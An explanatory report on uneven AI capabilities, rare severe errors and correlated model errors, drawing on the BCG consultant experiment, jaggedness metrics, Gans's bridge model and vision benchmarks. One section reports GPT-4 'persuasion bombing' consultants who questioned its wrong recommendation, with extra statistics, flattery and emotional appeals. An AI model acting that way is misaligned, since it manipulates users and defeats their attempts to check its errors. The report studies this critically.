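# Uneven AI capabilities and rare severe errors: how firms that rely on AI fare under competition

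## What are jagged capabilities and rare severe errors, and why might competition care about them?

Artificial intelligence systems now do much professional work well on average. However, their strengths and weaknesses do not follow the human pattern, so success on one task predicts little about success on a task that looks similar. Researchers call this uneven pattern a jagged capability profile. A few of the failures are rare severe errors, which happen on a small share of tasks but do far more damage than a typical failure. A firm that relies on AI is exposed to both uneven performance and severe errors while it competes with other firms. This raises an old question in the study of organizations about whether competition rewards steady performance or only good performance on average.

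A recent pair of tasks shows the unevenness. The entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes asking Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to rebuild, as a website, a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model went through Auden's published scholarship and annotated the poems with what Auden had written about them. Mollick checked the work, partly with other AI systems, and found no major errors. Mollick also asked it to explain why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered, and here it wrote confident readings that took no account of Auden's own remarks. To a teacher of literature these are neighboring jobs, two kinds of note on the same page. The repair took minutes once Mollick had pointed out the problem, but the model had not flagged it. (Mollick is unsure how much of this to blame on the model and how much on the instructions.)

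Older examples were cruder. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, mentions systems that summarize real books accurately but summarize nonexistent books with the same confidence. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, describes chatbots that advised a man to walk to a repair shop 50 meters away, although he needed to bring his car. Metz adds that many of the weaknesses people noticed in 2024 and early 2025 have since disappeared, and Mollick says the same of simple errors and hallucinations. The remaining weaknesses are harder to describe, and presumably harder for a busy firm to spot. Capabilities are also uneven on a much larger scale. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, contrasts the past year's rapid gains in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity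 with much smaller changes in the work of lawyers, architects and salespeople.

Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" in a 2023 working paper on management consultants. The journal *Organization Science* published the paper in March 2026, according to Harvard's D3 research institute (2026). A task lies inside the frontier if AI help improves the results and outside it if AI help worsens them. The term "jagged intelligence" comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, who used it in 2024 for systems that do some things extremely well and fail badly at others, when it is "not always obvious which is which."

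People now use "jagged" loosely for at least four things: unevenness between tasks, inconsistency between runs of the same task, variation in how severe errors are, and correlation of errors across users. A system can have one of these without the others, and a firm would deal with each differently.

### Uneven across tasks, inconsistent across runs

People are uneven too, so unevenness alone cannot be what makes AI strange. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, therefore measure a model against the human pattern. For each task $i$ they take the model's score $x_i$, subtract the human average $\mu_i$ and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

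$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Morris and colleagues cap extreme values of $z_i$, at 3 for instance, so that one superhuman skill does not dominate the result. The jaggedness index $J$ is the standard deviation of the $z_i$ across tasks. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, which gives $J = 1.50$. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scores 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations above the human average on the same tasks, and $J$ falls to 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to characterize a model, and they offer the numbers only to illustrate the method.

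A system that is equally bad at everything, relative to people, gets $J = 0$ and counts as perfectly smooth. Jaggedness concerns whether a user's experience with people carries over to the machine, not how good the machine is. A profile built from ten or twenty broad skills would also not show the difference between Mollick's two kinds of note, since both would probably fall under the same heading.

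Consistency is a separate property, which a system has if it gets the same outcome each time it is given the same task. Suppose two AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools) each succeed 80% of the time. One always fails the same 20 tasks out of every 100. The other succeeds in four out of five attempts at every task, and nobody can predict which attempt will fail. The two agents have the same accuracy but differ in consistency, which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure by running each task several times and recording the share $r$ of runs that succeed. Each task scores $(2r - 1)^2$, and the agent's consistency is the average score over all tasks.

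The agent with the fixed list of failures scores 1, because each of its success rates is either 0 or 1. The agent that fails one attempt in five on everything scores $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$. A firm could learn which 20 tasks the first agent fails and give them to people. It can't do this with the second agent because the failures are random, though running a task again and comparing the answers may help.

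The same ambiguity affects another common measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a stated success rate. At a 50% success rate, the time horizon does not show whether the system always fails the same half of the tasks or fails every task half the time.

### How much an error costs

Severity is how much harm or loss one error causes, as distinct from how often errors occur. It depends on the setting as much as on the mistake. A fabricated citation is a reference to a court decision, quotation or source that an AI system invented. It wastes a few minutes in a draft that a colleague checks, but it can do much more harm in a brief before a judge.

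The usual way to combine the two quantities is to multiply them. If errors occur on a share $p$ of jobs and each costs $s$, then

$$\text{expected loss per job} = p \times s$$

This summary is sensible, but it leaves out something important. Suppose two firms each do 1,000 jobs a year, and errors occur independently across jobs. Firm A makes many small errors, while Firm B makes an average of one large error a year.

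| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs with an error | 10% | 0.1% |
| Cost of one error, in dollars | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected loss per job, in dollars | 100 | 100 |
| Expected loss per year, in dollars | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Standard deviation of the yearly loss, in dollars | about 9,500 | about 100,000 |
| Chance of a year with no error | practically nil | 37% |
| Chance of losing 200,000 dollars or more in a year | practically nil | 26% |

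The averages are identical, but if a loss above 150,000 dollars in one year would close either firm, Firm A can expect to stay open indefinitely, while Firm B has about a 78% chance of closing within five years. With reserves of 500,000 dollars a year, however, Firm B would run out in fewer than one year in a thousand. So the spread of losses matters mainly to a firm that cannot absorb a bad year, or that must pay a lot for the capital to do so.

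Variance is the standard measure of this spread (the standard deviation in the table is its square root). It counts good and bad surprises alike, so a firm that occasionally does brilliant work also has a high variance. An argument against variance therefore applies to lucky successes as well as accidents.

The example makes Firm B's problem easier by assuming that all its severe errors cost the same known amount. Real losses vary in size. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large losses are common enough that a few of them make up much of the total, so a firm's own past average may be a poor guide to its future losses.

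### When many users fail together

Correlated errors are errors that different systems or firms make on the same tasks, so that one does not catch or offset another. Suppose 100 copies of Firm B share an insurer. If their errors are independent, the insurer expects to pay about 10 million dollars a year, give or take a million. If all 100 use the same AI system and the same kind of job makes it fail at every firm at once, the average is unchanged, but pooling the firms no longer evens out the insurer's costs. It pays nothing in 37% of years and 20 million dollars or more in 26%.

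Buying from different AI companies helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and asked how often two models, when both were wrong, had picked the same wrong answer. Random picking among the three wrong options would give one third. The average was 60%. Models from one company agreed more, as one would expect, but more accurate models also had more correlated errors even after the analysis allowed for shared origins. Forecasting shows a similar pattern. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82, so they tended to miss the same questions in the same direction. (Some of the answers may have leaked into the training data, which muddies those figures.)

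It is debatable how much of this is a defect of the models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that some questions are harder than others, so even two systems with nothing in common will both do well on the easy ones and badly on the hard ones. If two models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always succeed, and each model independently succeeds on 60% of the rest, each is still right 80% of the time, yet they agree on 76% of questions with no link between them. Whether models agree "too much" therefore depends on the baseline used for comparison.

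This objection matters a great deal to someone who wants to know why models make the same errors, but less to the insurer, who receives the claims together whether the cause is shared training data or a problem too hard for all the models. Kim and colleagues also avoid part of the objection by counting only cases in which both models are wrong, though some wrong answers are no doubt more likely than others.

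They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms choosing at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm ranked the applicants with a language model drawn at random from a set, around 20% got none. Some of that gap is justified, because a weak candidate is weak for every employer, but an applicant whom the models misjudge has few other employers to try.

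### Selection, and two meanings of reliability

Selection is the process by which some organizations survive and grow while others shrink or close, whether or not anyone intended it. It acts on results that outsiders can observe, such as sales, profits and product quality, and affects the routines behind those results only indirectly. Judged by those results, Firm B looks like the better firm in the 37% of years when it has no errors. If it also charges less, perhaps because it skips some checking, it may take customers from Firm A for several years before its first bad year.

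This report tests the claim that competition favors organizations whose performance varies little. The best-known version comes from the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman, who argued in 1984 that selection favors reliable and accountable organizations. In a strong form, the claim implies that a firm with steady, unremarkable results tends to outlast a rival with a better average but wider swings. If that is right, adopting AI that makes rare severe errors puts a firm at a disadvantage that its average output doesn't show. If it is wrong, the firms that adopt AI fastest may win despite their accidents, and clients and the public will bear the harm.

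Two fields use the word "reliable" differently. In organization theory, it means that performance varies little, so the customer gets the promised quality at the promised time. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) discuss reliability together with accountability, such as a care provider's ability to show that its doctors followed accepted forms of treatment. In the theory they describe, both qualities require structures that stay stable over time, which an organization builds by formalizing its goals and standardizing what its people do.

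Engineers ask for more than the sociologists do. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power and identified four requirements for AI agents. Consistency, as above, is closest to the sociologists' meaning. Robustness means that an agent keeps working when a tool breaks or a customer words the same request differently. Predictability means that users can tell when an agent is likely to fail. This depends partly on calibration, which is how well a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it is well calibrated, answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. But calibration is not enough, because a system that is right on 80% of jobs and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, yet users can't tell from its confidence which jobs it will get wrong.

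The remaining requirement is bounded severity, which means that the damage stays within limits even when the system fails. American aviation regulators, for instance, set a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues score bounded severity as the chance of a violation times its expected severity, as in the expected loss above. They leave it out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

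A firm can be reliable in one of these senses but not the other. A company that always delivers a mediocre product on the promised day is reliable in the sociologists' sense. Firm B also appears reliable in that sense during a run of years without a severe error. An engineer who knew its error rates would have called it unreliable from the start, because one job in a thousand goes wrong so badly that the firm may not survive.

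## What happened when consultants used AI on tasks that looked alike?

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from an experiment in which Boston Consulting Group (BCG) gave some of its consultants GPT-4, the strongest model available in mid-2023. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports that consultants with GPT-4 did much better than those without it on 18 product-development tasks, but much worse on a strategy case that seemed no harder.

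Two less obvious results matter most to a firm that wants to control its errors. Consultants who got the strategy case wrong with AI wrote up their answers more convincingly than those who got it wrong without it. Consultants who received AI and guidance on prompting gave fewer correct answers than those who received only AI.

### The design

The 758 participants made up about 7% of BCG's individual contributors, and BCG admits only around 1% of applicants. The researchers assigned 385 of them to develop a new shoe and the other 373 to advise a fictional clothing company. Nobody did both, so the experiment can't show AI helping a consultant on one task and hurting the same consultant on the other.

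Each consultant first did a similar task without AI, as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions: no AI, a chat tool running GPT-4, or the same tool plus videos and documents on how to prompt it well. Nearly everyone who had the tool used it.

The consultants had an incentive to do the tasks well. Those who made an honest effort earned recognition that counted toward their annual bonus, except for the bottom 5% of performers, and supervisors learned who was in the top 20%. BCG collected the data and employed three of the nine authors, but the whole author team did the analysis.

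| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe tasks** | | | |
| Consultants | 130 | 129 | 126 |
| Share of the 18 tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Quality, on a scale of 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| **Brand case** | | | |
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Correct recommendations | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
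| Coherence, on a scale of 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

### The shoe tasks, and a gain that shrank from 40% to 32%

In the shoe arm, the consultants had 90 minutes to take a product from first idea to launch. They proposed at least ten shoes for a neglected market, divided the market into segments, and wrote a press release and an inspirational memo to employees. The researchers had tested these tasks beforehand to confirm that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple prompts, so the tasks were inside the frontier by design.

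On average, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and reached the last one 25.1% sooner. Their work also received higher scores from graders who did not know which group an answer came from and who judged creativity, analysis, writing or persuasiveness, depending on the task. The published rank statistics imply that a randomly chosen consultant with GPT-4 would outscore a randomly chosen consultant without AI about 93% of the time, or 98% if the GPT-4 user also had the overview.

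The percentage improvement is harder to determine. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) put it at about 40% in the working paper of the same title, while the 2026 version reports about 32%. Both versions use the same consultants, answers, and completion and timing figures, but the grades differ. For the 2023 version, two people drawn from BCG and a leading MBA program graded each answer, while for the 2026 version, three people from a pool of ten MBA students did.

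Under the 2023 grades, consultants without AI averaged 4.10, and AI added an average of 1.65 points across the two groups that used it. Under the 2026 grades, those without AI averaged 4.38, and AI added 1.39 points. The percentage gain therefore fell mostly because AI added fewer points, and partly because the baseline was higher. Neither version explains the change, though the new set of graders is the likely reason.

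Percentage gains on a 1-to-10 scale depend heavily on who does the grading. GPT-4 also graded the answers and gave the consultants without AI a higher score, 7.1, so a similar gain in points came to only 17% to 19%. Scores from graders with experience in footwear design showed a gain of 36% to 39% across all 18 tasks. When design students rated only the creativity of individual shoe ideas, the gain was 12% to 14%. All these graders preferred the AI-aided work, so the direction of the effect is well supported.

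Weaker consultants seem to have gained more than stronger ones. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard reports that those who scored in the bottom half on the baseline task improved by 31%, and those in the top half by 11%. These figures compare each group with its own baseline score, which probably exaggerates the difference. Some people land in the bottom half because they performed below their usual level, and they would have done better on the next task without help.

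How did the consultants use the tool? The 2023 version has a measure of copying, which the researchers call retainment. For each answer $a$, they found the most similar response $r^*$ that GPT-4 had given that consultant and counted the character edits $d$ needed to turn one into the other:

$$\text{retainment}(a) = 1 - \frac{d(a, r^*)}{\max(\text{length of } a,\ \text{length of } r^*)}$$

A retainment value of 1 means a verbatim copy of GPT-4's text. The most common average was about 0.87, which a consultant could reach by pasting in a response and changing a few words. On these tasks, consultants who kept more of the text tended to score higher, and those who had seen the overview kept more of it. High retainment doesn't necessarily mean carelessness, since a consultant could refine a response through many prompts before pasting it in.

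Copying also made the consultants' work more alike. Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared the shoe ideas by meaning and found that AI users' ideas resembled one another more than those of people working alone. Ideas that GPT-4 produced on its own were the most alike. A firm whose consultants all start from the same model loses some of the variety that might have exposed a bad idea, so its consultants may make the same errors. However, the study compared ideas rather than mistakes, so it is only indirect evidence of correlated errors.

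### The brand case

For the other arm, the researchers wanted a task that capable consultants would get right but GPT-4 would get wrong if someone simply pasted in the instructions and files. They started with the kind of business case BCG uses in job interviews and went through several versions.

The client is a clothing company called Kleding with three brands, for men, women and children. Its chief executive wants to know which one to invest in to increase revenue. The consultant receives a spreadsheet of financial data for each brand and a file of interviews with company insiders, and has up to an hour to write a note of 500 to 750 words that recommends a brand and suggests how to improve it. (In the baseline task, the same chief executive had asked about the company's stores, franchises and online sales.)

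The interviews contain details that change what the figures in the spreadsheet mean. The spreadsheet looks complete, and anyone who works only from its figures can reach a definite recommendation, but a reader who also takes the interviews into account recommends a different brand. According to the Harvard institute, GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed the crucial point in the interviews. It therefore argued clearly for the wrong brand.

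Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand. With GPT-4 the share was 70.6%, and with GPT-4 and the overview it was 60%. Taking the two AI groups together, the share of wrong recommendations rose from about 15% to 35%. (The abstract of the 2026 paper describes consultants with AI as "19% less likely" to be correct. The difference is 19 percentage points, or about 23% of the original rate.)

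Consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 percentage points less likely to be right than their colleagues. Using the tool with the overview lowered accuracy by about twice as much.

Most people with AI still got the case right despite the model's mistake. Consultants could read the interviews themselves, and many evidently did. Those with AI finished 7 to 12 minutes sooner on average, although the incentives did not reward speed. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* attributes the errors to overreliance, and the shorter working times fit that explanation. The paper also warns that the effects may differ in workplaces that pay for speed. A firm under pressure to cut its prices might be such a workplace, and its staff would have even less reason to open the second file.

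The overview gave guidance on prompting, which is a different skill from noticing when a model is wrong. It improved quality in the shoe arm, but in the brand case the group that received it was about 11 percentage points less accurate than the group with the tool alone. This difference is significant only at the 10% level, so it is safer to conclude that the overview failed to help than that it did harm. The overview may have made people more willing to rely on the model, which would have raised their scores where the model was good and lowered their accuracy where it was wrong. The extra copying in the shoe arm and the extra time saved in the brand case are consistent with this explanation, although the researchers did not measure trust directly.

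### Wrong answers that read well

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also had BCG consultants who had not taken part and business students with grading experience grade the brand recommendations for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. None of the graders knew the right answer, so they were in roughly the position of a client, who hires consultants because the answer is not known.

Recommendations written with AI scored 1.05 points higher for coherence, or 1.47 with the overview. Among consultants who worked without AI, correct recommendations averaged 5.95 and wrong ones 5.33, a gap of 0.63. So coherence was a weak sign of correctness even without AI, and AI raised coherence scores by about twice that gap.

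GPT-4 also made wrong recommendations more coherent. After adjustment for baseline scores and other characteristics, it raised their coherence scores by 1.78 points on its own and by 1.45 points with the overview. Adding these gains to the average for wrong recommendations written without AI gives a score of about 7, a full point above correct recommendations written without AI.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Only 20 consultants got the case wrong without AI, and the margins of error on the two gains run from just above zero to about three points. In the 2023 version, the same comparison was significant only at the 10% level. The consultants who got the case wrong without AI may also have been weaker in general, whereas those who got it wrong with AI included some who would have been right without it. The second group might therefore have written better notes anyway. Adjusting for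 baseline scores removes some of this difference, but probably not all.

The result for all recommendations together is much firmer because it rests on random assignment. AI made the notes more convincing but less often correct. A firm that relies on a senior colleague to judge whether a note is coherent may therefore miss the errors, though better kinds of checking might catch them. Clients who compare two notes by how well they are argued will tend to prefer the AI-aided one, and may not learn for a long time if the advice is wrong.

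The same finding casts some doubt on the distinction between the two arms. The researchers scored the shoe tasks by how good the answers seemed to graders, and the brand case by whether the answer was right according to an answer key. If they had scored the brand case only for coherence, AI would have improved the results by 18% to 25%, and the case would have counted as inside the frontier.

Most of the shoe tasks have no single right answer, so the lack of an answer key is not a reason to dismiss the gains on them. The graders with footwear experience confirmed the gains, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues take the agreement between different kinds of grader as evidence that polished text did not simply fool people. But those graders had no answer key either, and an average quality score would not reveal a rare severe error, such as a false claim about a competitor in an otherwise excellent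 press release.

### Arguing with the model

Several of the same researchers went back to the records of the brand case to see how the 244 consultants who had GPT-4 used it. Their article for Fortune (2026) describes three styles. About 60% were "cyborgs", who worked with the model on every part of the job, moving back and forth between its text and their own. Others were "centaurs", who divided the work with the model. One centaur in the 2023 version worked out the recommendation alone, then asked GPT-4 to turn the supporting facts into a memo. The rest were "self-automators".

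The centaur's approach looks well suited to this case because it keeps the model away from the step it gets wrong. But it works only if the consultant already knows which step that is, which is hard when the model's abilities are uneven. The researchers found that the three styles led to very different outcomes. However, the consultants chose their own styles, so a careful analyst may have been more likely both to divide the work and to get the answer right. An experiment that assigned the styles at random would separate the effect of the style from the effect of the consultant's carefulness.

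Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes another follow-up, in which Randazzo and colleagues studied 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's recommendation by questioning it. The researchers classified the model's replies and found that it rarely changed its recommendation. At first it gave more statistics to support its original choice. When a consultant pressed further, it apologized, flattered the consultant and promised to be transparent, but kept the same recommendation. If the questions continued, it used a wider range of appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to the consultant's feelings. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing."

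This suggests one way a conscientious person could still end up with the wrong brand. They might try to check an answer by asking the model whether it is sure, but the reply comes from the same system that made the mistake and may add more argument without evidence. Going back to the interview file would have been a real check. Walsh does not report how many of the 72 gave up a correct view because of the model's replies, so it is unclear how much of the fall in accuracy this explains. The consultants who questioned the model were also a self-selected group.

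The education writer Stephen Downes has criticized the persuasion study for using a 2023 version of GPT-4. This is fair, as a newer model might respond to a challenge quite differently, by correcting itself or by agreeing too readily. He also objects that the case may not have a "correct" answer, in which case it was reasonable for the model to defend its answer.

That objection would also undermine the main result, but the evidence is mostly against it. More than five in six consultants working without AI picked the same brand out of three, which would be unlikely if the choice were a matter of taste. BCG consultants may share a way of reading such cases, and another firm might defend a different choice. Even then, AI moved consultants away from the answer their own profession regards as right, which is the standard they are judged by.

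### How much one failing task can show

The brand case was the only task outside the frontier, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They built and tested the task until GPT-4 failed at it. In the 2023 version they add that such a task was difficult to design because GPT-4 was so capable. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary consulting work includes tasks outside the frontier, but not how common they are. The researchers chose both the 18 tasks inside the frontier and the one outside it, so that ratio doesn't measure their frequency.

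A firm would need to know what share $q$ of its jobs resemble the brand case. If AI makes no difference to correctness on the other jobs, it adds about $0.19q$ wrong recommendations per job. That is about one extra wrong recommendation in every 100 jobs if $q$ is 5%, and nearly six if $q$ is 30%. The experiment provides the 0.19, for one model and one case, but no estimate of $q$. It also doesn't provide the cost of an error, because Kleding is fictional. The failure was frequent enough to measure with a few hundred people, unlike the rare severe errors that worry an insurer.

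The two sets of tasks also may not have looked alike, since inventing a shoe and reconciling a spreadsheet with interviews are visibly different activities. Perhaps a consultant could learn a simple rule, such as trusting AI with drafting and distrusting it when two sources conflict. The researchers did design both sets to be of comparable complexity, and 11 senior BCG executives agreed that the skills involved matter in the job. The researchers registered their main analyses in advance, but the registration did not mention a jagged frontier or describe the tasks in detail. The jagged frontier is an interpretation of the measured effects, which don't depend on it.

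Other experiments fit a rule of this kind fairly well. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that AI systems tend to bring larger gains in creating content than in making decisions. The BCG experiment also shows that both effects can occur among the same kind of professionals doing parts of the same job.

The evidence is less clear on who gains and who loses. Choi and Schwarcz found that AI helped weak law students a great deal in exams but lowered the performance of strong ones. Otis and colleagues found the reverse among small business owners in Kenya, where strong performers benefited from AI advice and weak ones did worse, with no effect overall. So a firm can't assume that its best people will use AI safely or that its weakest people need it most. After a follow-up experiment in 2024, BCG also warned that employees who get help from AI with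 unfamiliar work may lack the knowledge to see when it is wrong.

The brand case is best read as a historical result, because GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023 is several generations old. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect tasks to move inside the frontier as new models appear, and a current model is unlikely to miss a clue in a short file of interviews. But Mollick's two kinds of literary note, described earlier, show that a model from late 2026 can still do well on one task and badly on a similar one.

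Newer models also make serious mistakes in tests on consulting work. Catalant's *The Expertise Ceiling* describes specialist tasks on which Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, did best in the operations category. In one manufacturing task, a model recommended cleaning a mounting surface while the machine was running, which is impossible and breaks safety rules. Catalant runs a marketplace for human consultants, so it has an interest in finding such errors. The example also doesn't show that the task lies outside the frontier. Showing that would require comparing consultants who had the model's help with consultants who did not. An experienced engineer would probably have rejected the advice at once, but a generalist in a hurry might have passed it on to the client.

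## Why does a system succeed at one task and fail at its neighbor?

Researchers can partly explain why AI systems fail at some tasks and not at similar ones, but no explanation yet lets a firm predict which tasks its system will get wrong. Even measuring the unevenness is hard, because the result depends on which tasks are included.

For example, the jaggedness index described earlier fell from 1.50 to 0.91 between two Gemini models in the illustration by Morris and colleagues. The fall came entirely from the visual puzzles, where the score rose from 41% to 75% and passed the human average of 64.2%. The mathematics score also rose, from 13.2 to 14.25 out of 15, but that alone would have made the profile slightly more jagged.

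With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the standardized scores, so another pair of tasks could reverse the trend. If the puzzles were replaced by a task that nearly everyone can do and both models fail badly, both would score at the cap of −3, and the index would rise from about 2.5 for one model to about 2.6 for the other. The cap also hides large differences in performance on such tasks, which are the ones people usually have in mind when they call AI jagged. Because the human standard deviation is tiny on these tasks, any clear shortfall hits the cap, whether the model gets 10% right or 70%.

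### How uneven current models are

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a test made up of such tasks. One is to count the closed loops in a tangle of rope, and another is to follow a trail of footprints from stone to stone and say where it ends. A program draws the underlying geometry, so the right answer is certain, and an image generator then makes the drawing look like a photograph. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per picture. The best of six AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 items (10.6%) and none on 11 of the 17 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which topped most rankings for reasoning and coding at the time, scored 3.5%.

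Longer reasoning barely helped. Moving GPT-5.5 from its lowest to its highest effort setting raised the cost nearly a hundredfold and accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%. When the models had to trace a route, they usually went wrong within the first step or two. Agents that could write and run their own image-analysis code did much better, and the one built on Fable 5 reached 50.6%. But some of their mistakes cast doubt on whether a system can check itself. In one maze, an agent's code mistook a shadowed hedge for a corridor, and the agent accepted the resulting path. The error was visible in the agent's own marked-up picture, but the agent missed it because of the same difficulty with reading images that had made the code necessary.

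ActiveVision's five items per task are too few to rank the tasks by difficulty, but enough to show some large differences. Rodriguez Salgado (2026) tested models on 110 computer-drawn maze images, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79% of them. The same model solved none of ActiveVision's five realistic mazes. If its true success rate there were also 79%, five straight failures would happen about once in 2,500 tries. Rodriguez Salgado found that the models usually converted the image into a grid of text and then searched the grid for a path. That probably explains the difference between two tasks that look alike to a person, since a photograph of hedges is harder to convert into a grid than a clean drawing.

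OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does better on visual tasks, but still very unevenly. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 55 benchmarks and compared its scores with human scores where earlier studies had reported them. The table shows some of the results.

| Capability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting medical images | 86.0 | 45.5 |
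| Mathematics with diagrams | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Counting objects | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Locating a described object in a 3D scene | 73.8 | 95.0 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 |

The human scores come from different studies with different participants, so small gaps mean little. But the contrast between the medical images and the pathology slides is far too large for those differences to explain. Judging from examples, Rasheed and colleagues suggest that models can find the right structures on a slide but struggle to tell cell types apart. A hospital impressed by the model's reading of chest X-rays could easily overestimate how well it would read pathology slides.

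Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *HumanSightBench* that GPT-6 Astra solved only 27.5% of their counting questions, even with three attempts at each, but scored 83.4% on telling fine details apart. Their choice of questions helps explain why the counting score is so far below 82.7%. They kept questions that ordinary people could answer and removed those that AI models already answered reliably. The 27.5% is therefore a score on the difficult remainder, and is a poor guide to how often the model would miscount boxes in a warehouse. *Visual Cipher Bench* (2026) also found uneven performance, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 80% on spatial manipulation and at most 13.3% on each of the other three categories.

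### A bridge with uneven spans

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans analyzes how this kind of unevenness affects a user who can't see it. In his model, all tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task has a correct numerical answer, and the answers drift randomly along the line. They follow a Brownian motion, so the difference between two answers has an average of zero and a variance equal to the distance between the tasks. The AI system has the correct answers at some scattered points and must estimate those in between.

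For a task $x$ between two known points $a$ and $b$, the best guess lies on the straight line joining the two known answers. The expected squared error of that guess is

$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}$$

The error is zero at a known point and greatest in the middle of the gap. It peaks at 0.5 in a gap of length 2 and at 2 in a gap of length 8. The average error over a gap of length $X$ is $X/6$, so it grows in proportion to the gap.

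Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 meters. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 meters. But someone who walks across spends only 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is

$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8 \text{ meters}$$

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A user who can tolerate an average of up to 6 meters would wrongly accept the bridge based on the engineer's figure. But if the user could see the pylons, the bridge would be useful, because they could cross only the short spans.

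The size of the effect depends on how much the gaps vary relative to their average. If $\text{CV}$ is their standard deviation divided by their average, then

$$\text{experienced gap} = \text{average gap} \times (1 + \text{CV}^2)$$

The bridge has a standard deviation of 3 meters and an average of 5 meters, so the factor is 1.36. If the known points fall completely at random, $\text{CV}$ is 1, and the gap a user experiences is twice the average gap.

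More training data or a larger model adds known points, which is like adding pylons. If the number of pylons doubles and the pattern stays the same, the spans are 1 and 4 meters long. The average span falls to 2.5 meters and the average the walker experiences falls to 3.4, but the ratio between them is still 1.36, and the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the long spans. If the points are placed at random, the ratio stays at 2 however many there are. Gans therefore expects surprising failures to persist as benchmark scores improve.

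The argument concerns relative unevenness, but the walker may care more about absolute unevenness. Someone who fears only spans above 6 meters has nothing to worry about once the longest is 4 meters. The bridge would become smoother when measured in meters, but not when measured by a ratio.

The placement of new pylons also matters. Putting one in the middle of every 8-meter span gives spans of 2, 4 and 4 meters, and an experienced average of 3.6 meters. That is nearly as good as doubling the number of pylons, with half as many new ones, and the ratio falls to 1.08. Gans calls this improving "regularity". In practice, it means finding the clusters of tasks where a model fails and collecting data for them. Developers can only fill gaps that somebody has found, so rare failures will probably be the last to be fixed.

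In Gans's model, error changes gradually along the line, so a user who knew how far apart two tasks were for the system would have a fair idea of the risk. Failures are surprising because Gans assumes that users lack this knowledge. The two kinds of maze suggest that this assumption is realistic, since tasks that are close together for a person can be far apart for an AI system.

### When benchmarks mislead

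Gans argues that benchmarks make a system look more reliable than its users find it, by a factor of two if the known points are random. This holds only if the benchmark, like the engineer's calculation, gives each gap equal weight, however many tasks fall inside it. An engineer who picked random footsteps and measured the span under each would also get 6.8 meters. If a benchmark samples tasks as often as users meet them, the discrepancy disappears, even though the system is just as uneven.

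Gans thinks benchmarks often don't sample tasks the way users do, but offers no measurements. In *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, Zora Wang and colleagues compared the examples in tests of AI agents with statistics on American jobs, and found that the tests focus heavily on software development. This shows that these benchmarks differ from ordinary work, but not that they weight gaps equally or overstate the models' abilities for every user. They might be about right for a software firm. A test like HumanSightBench instead understates the models' abilities, because its builders deliberately looked for gaps.

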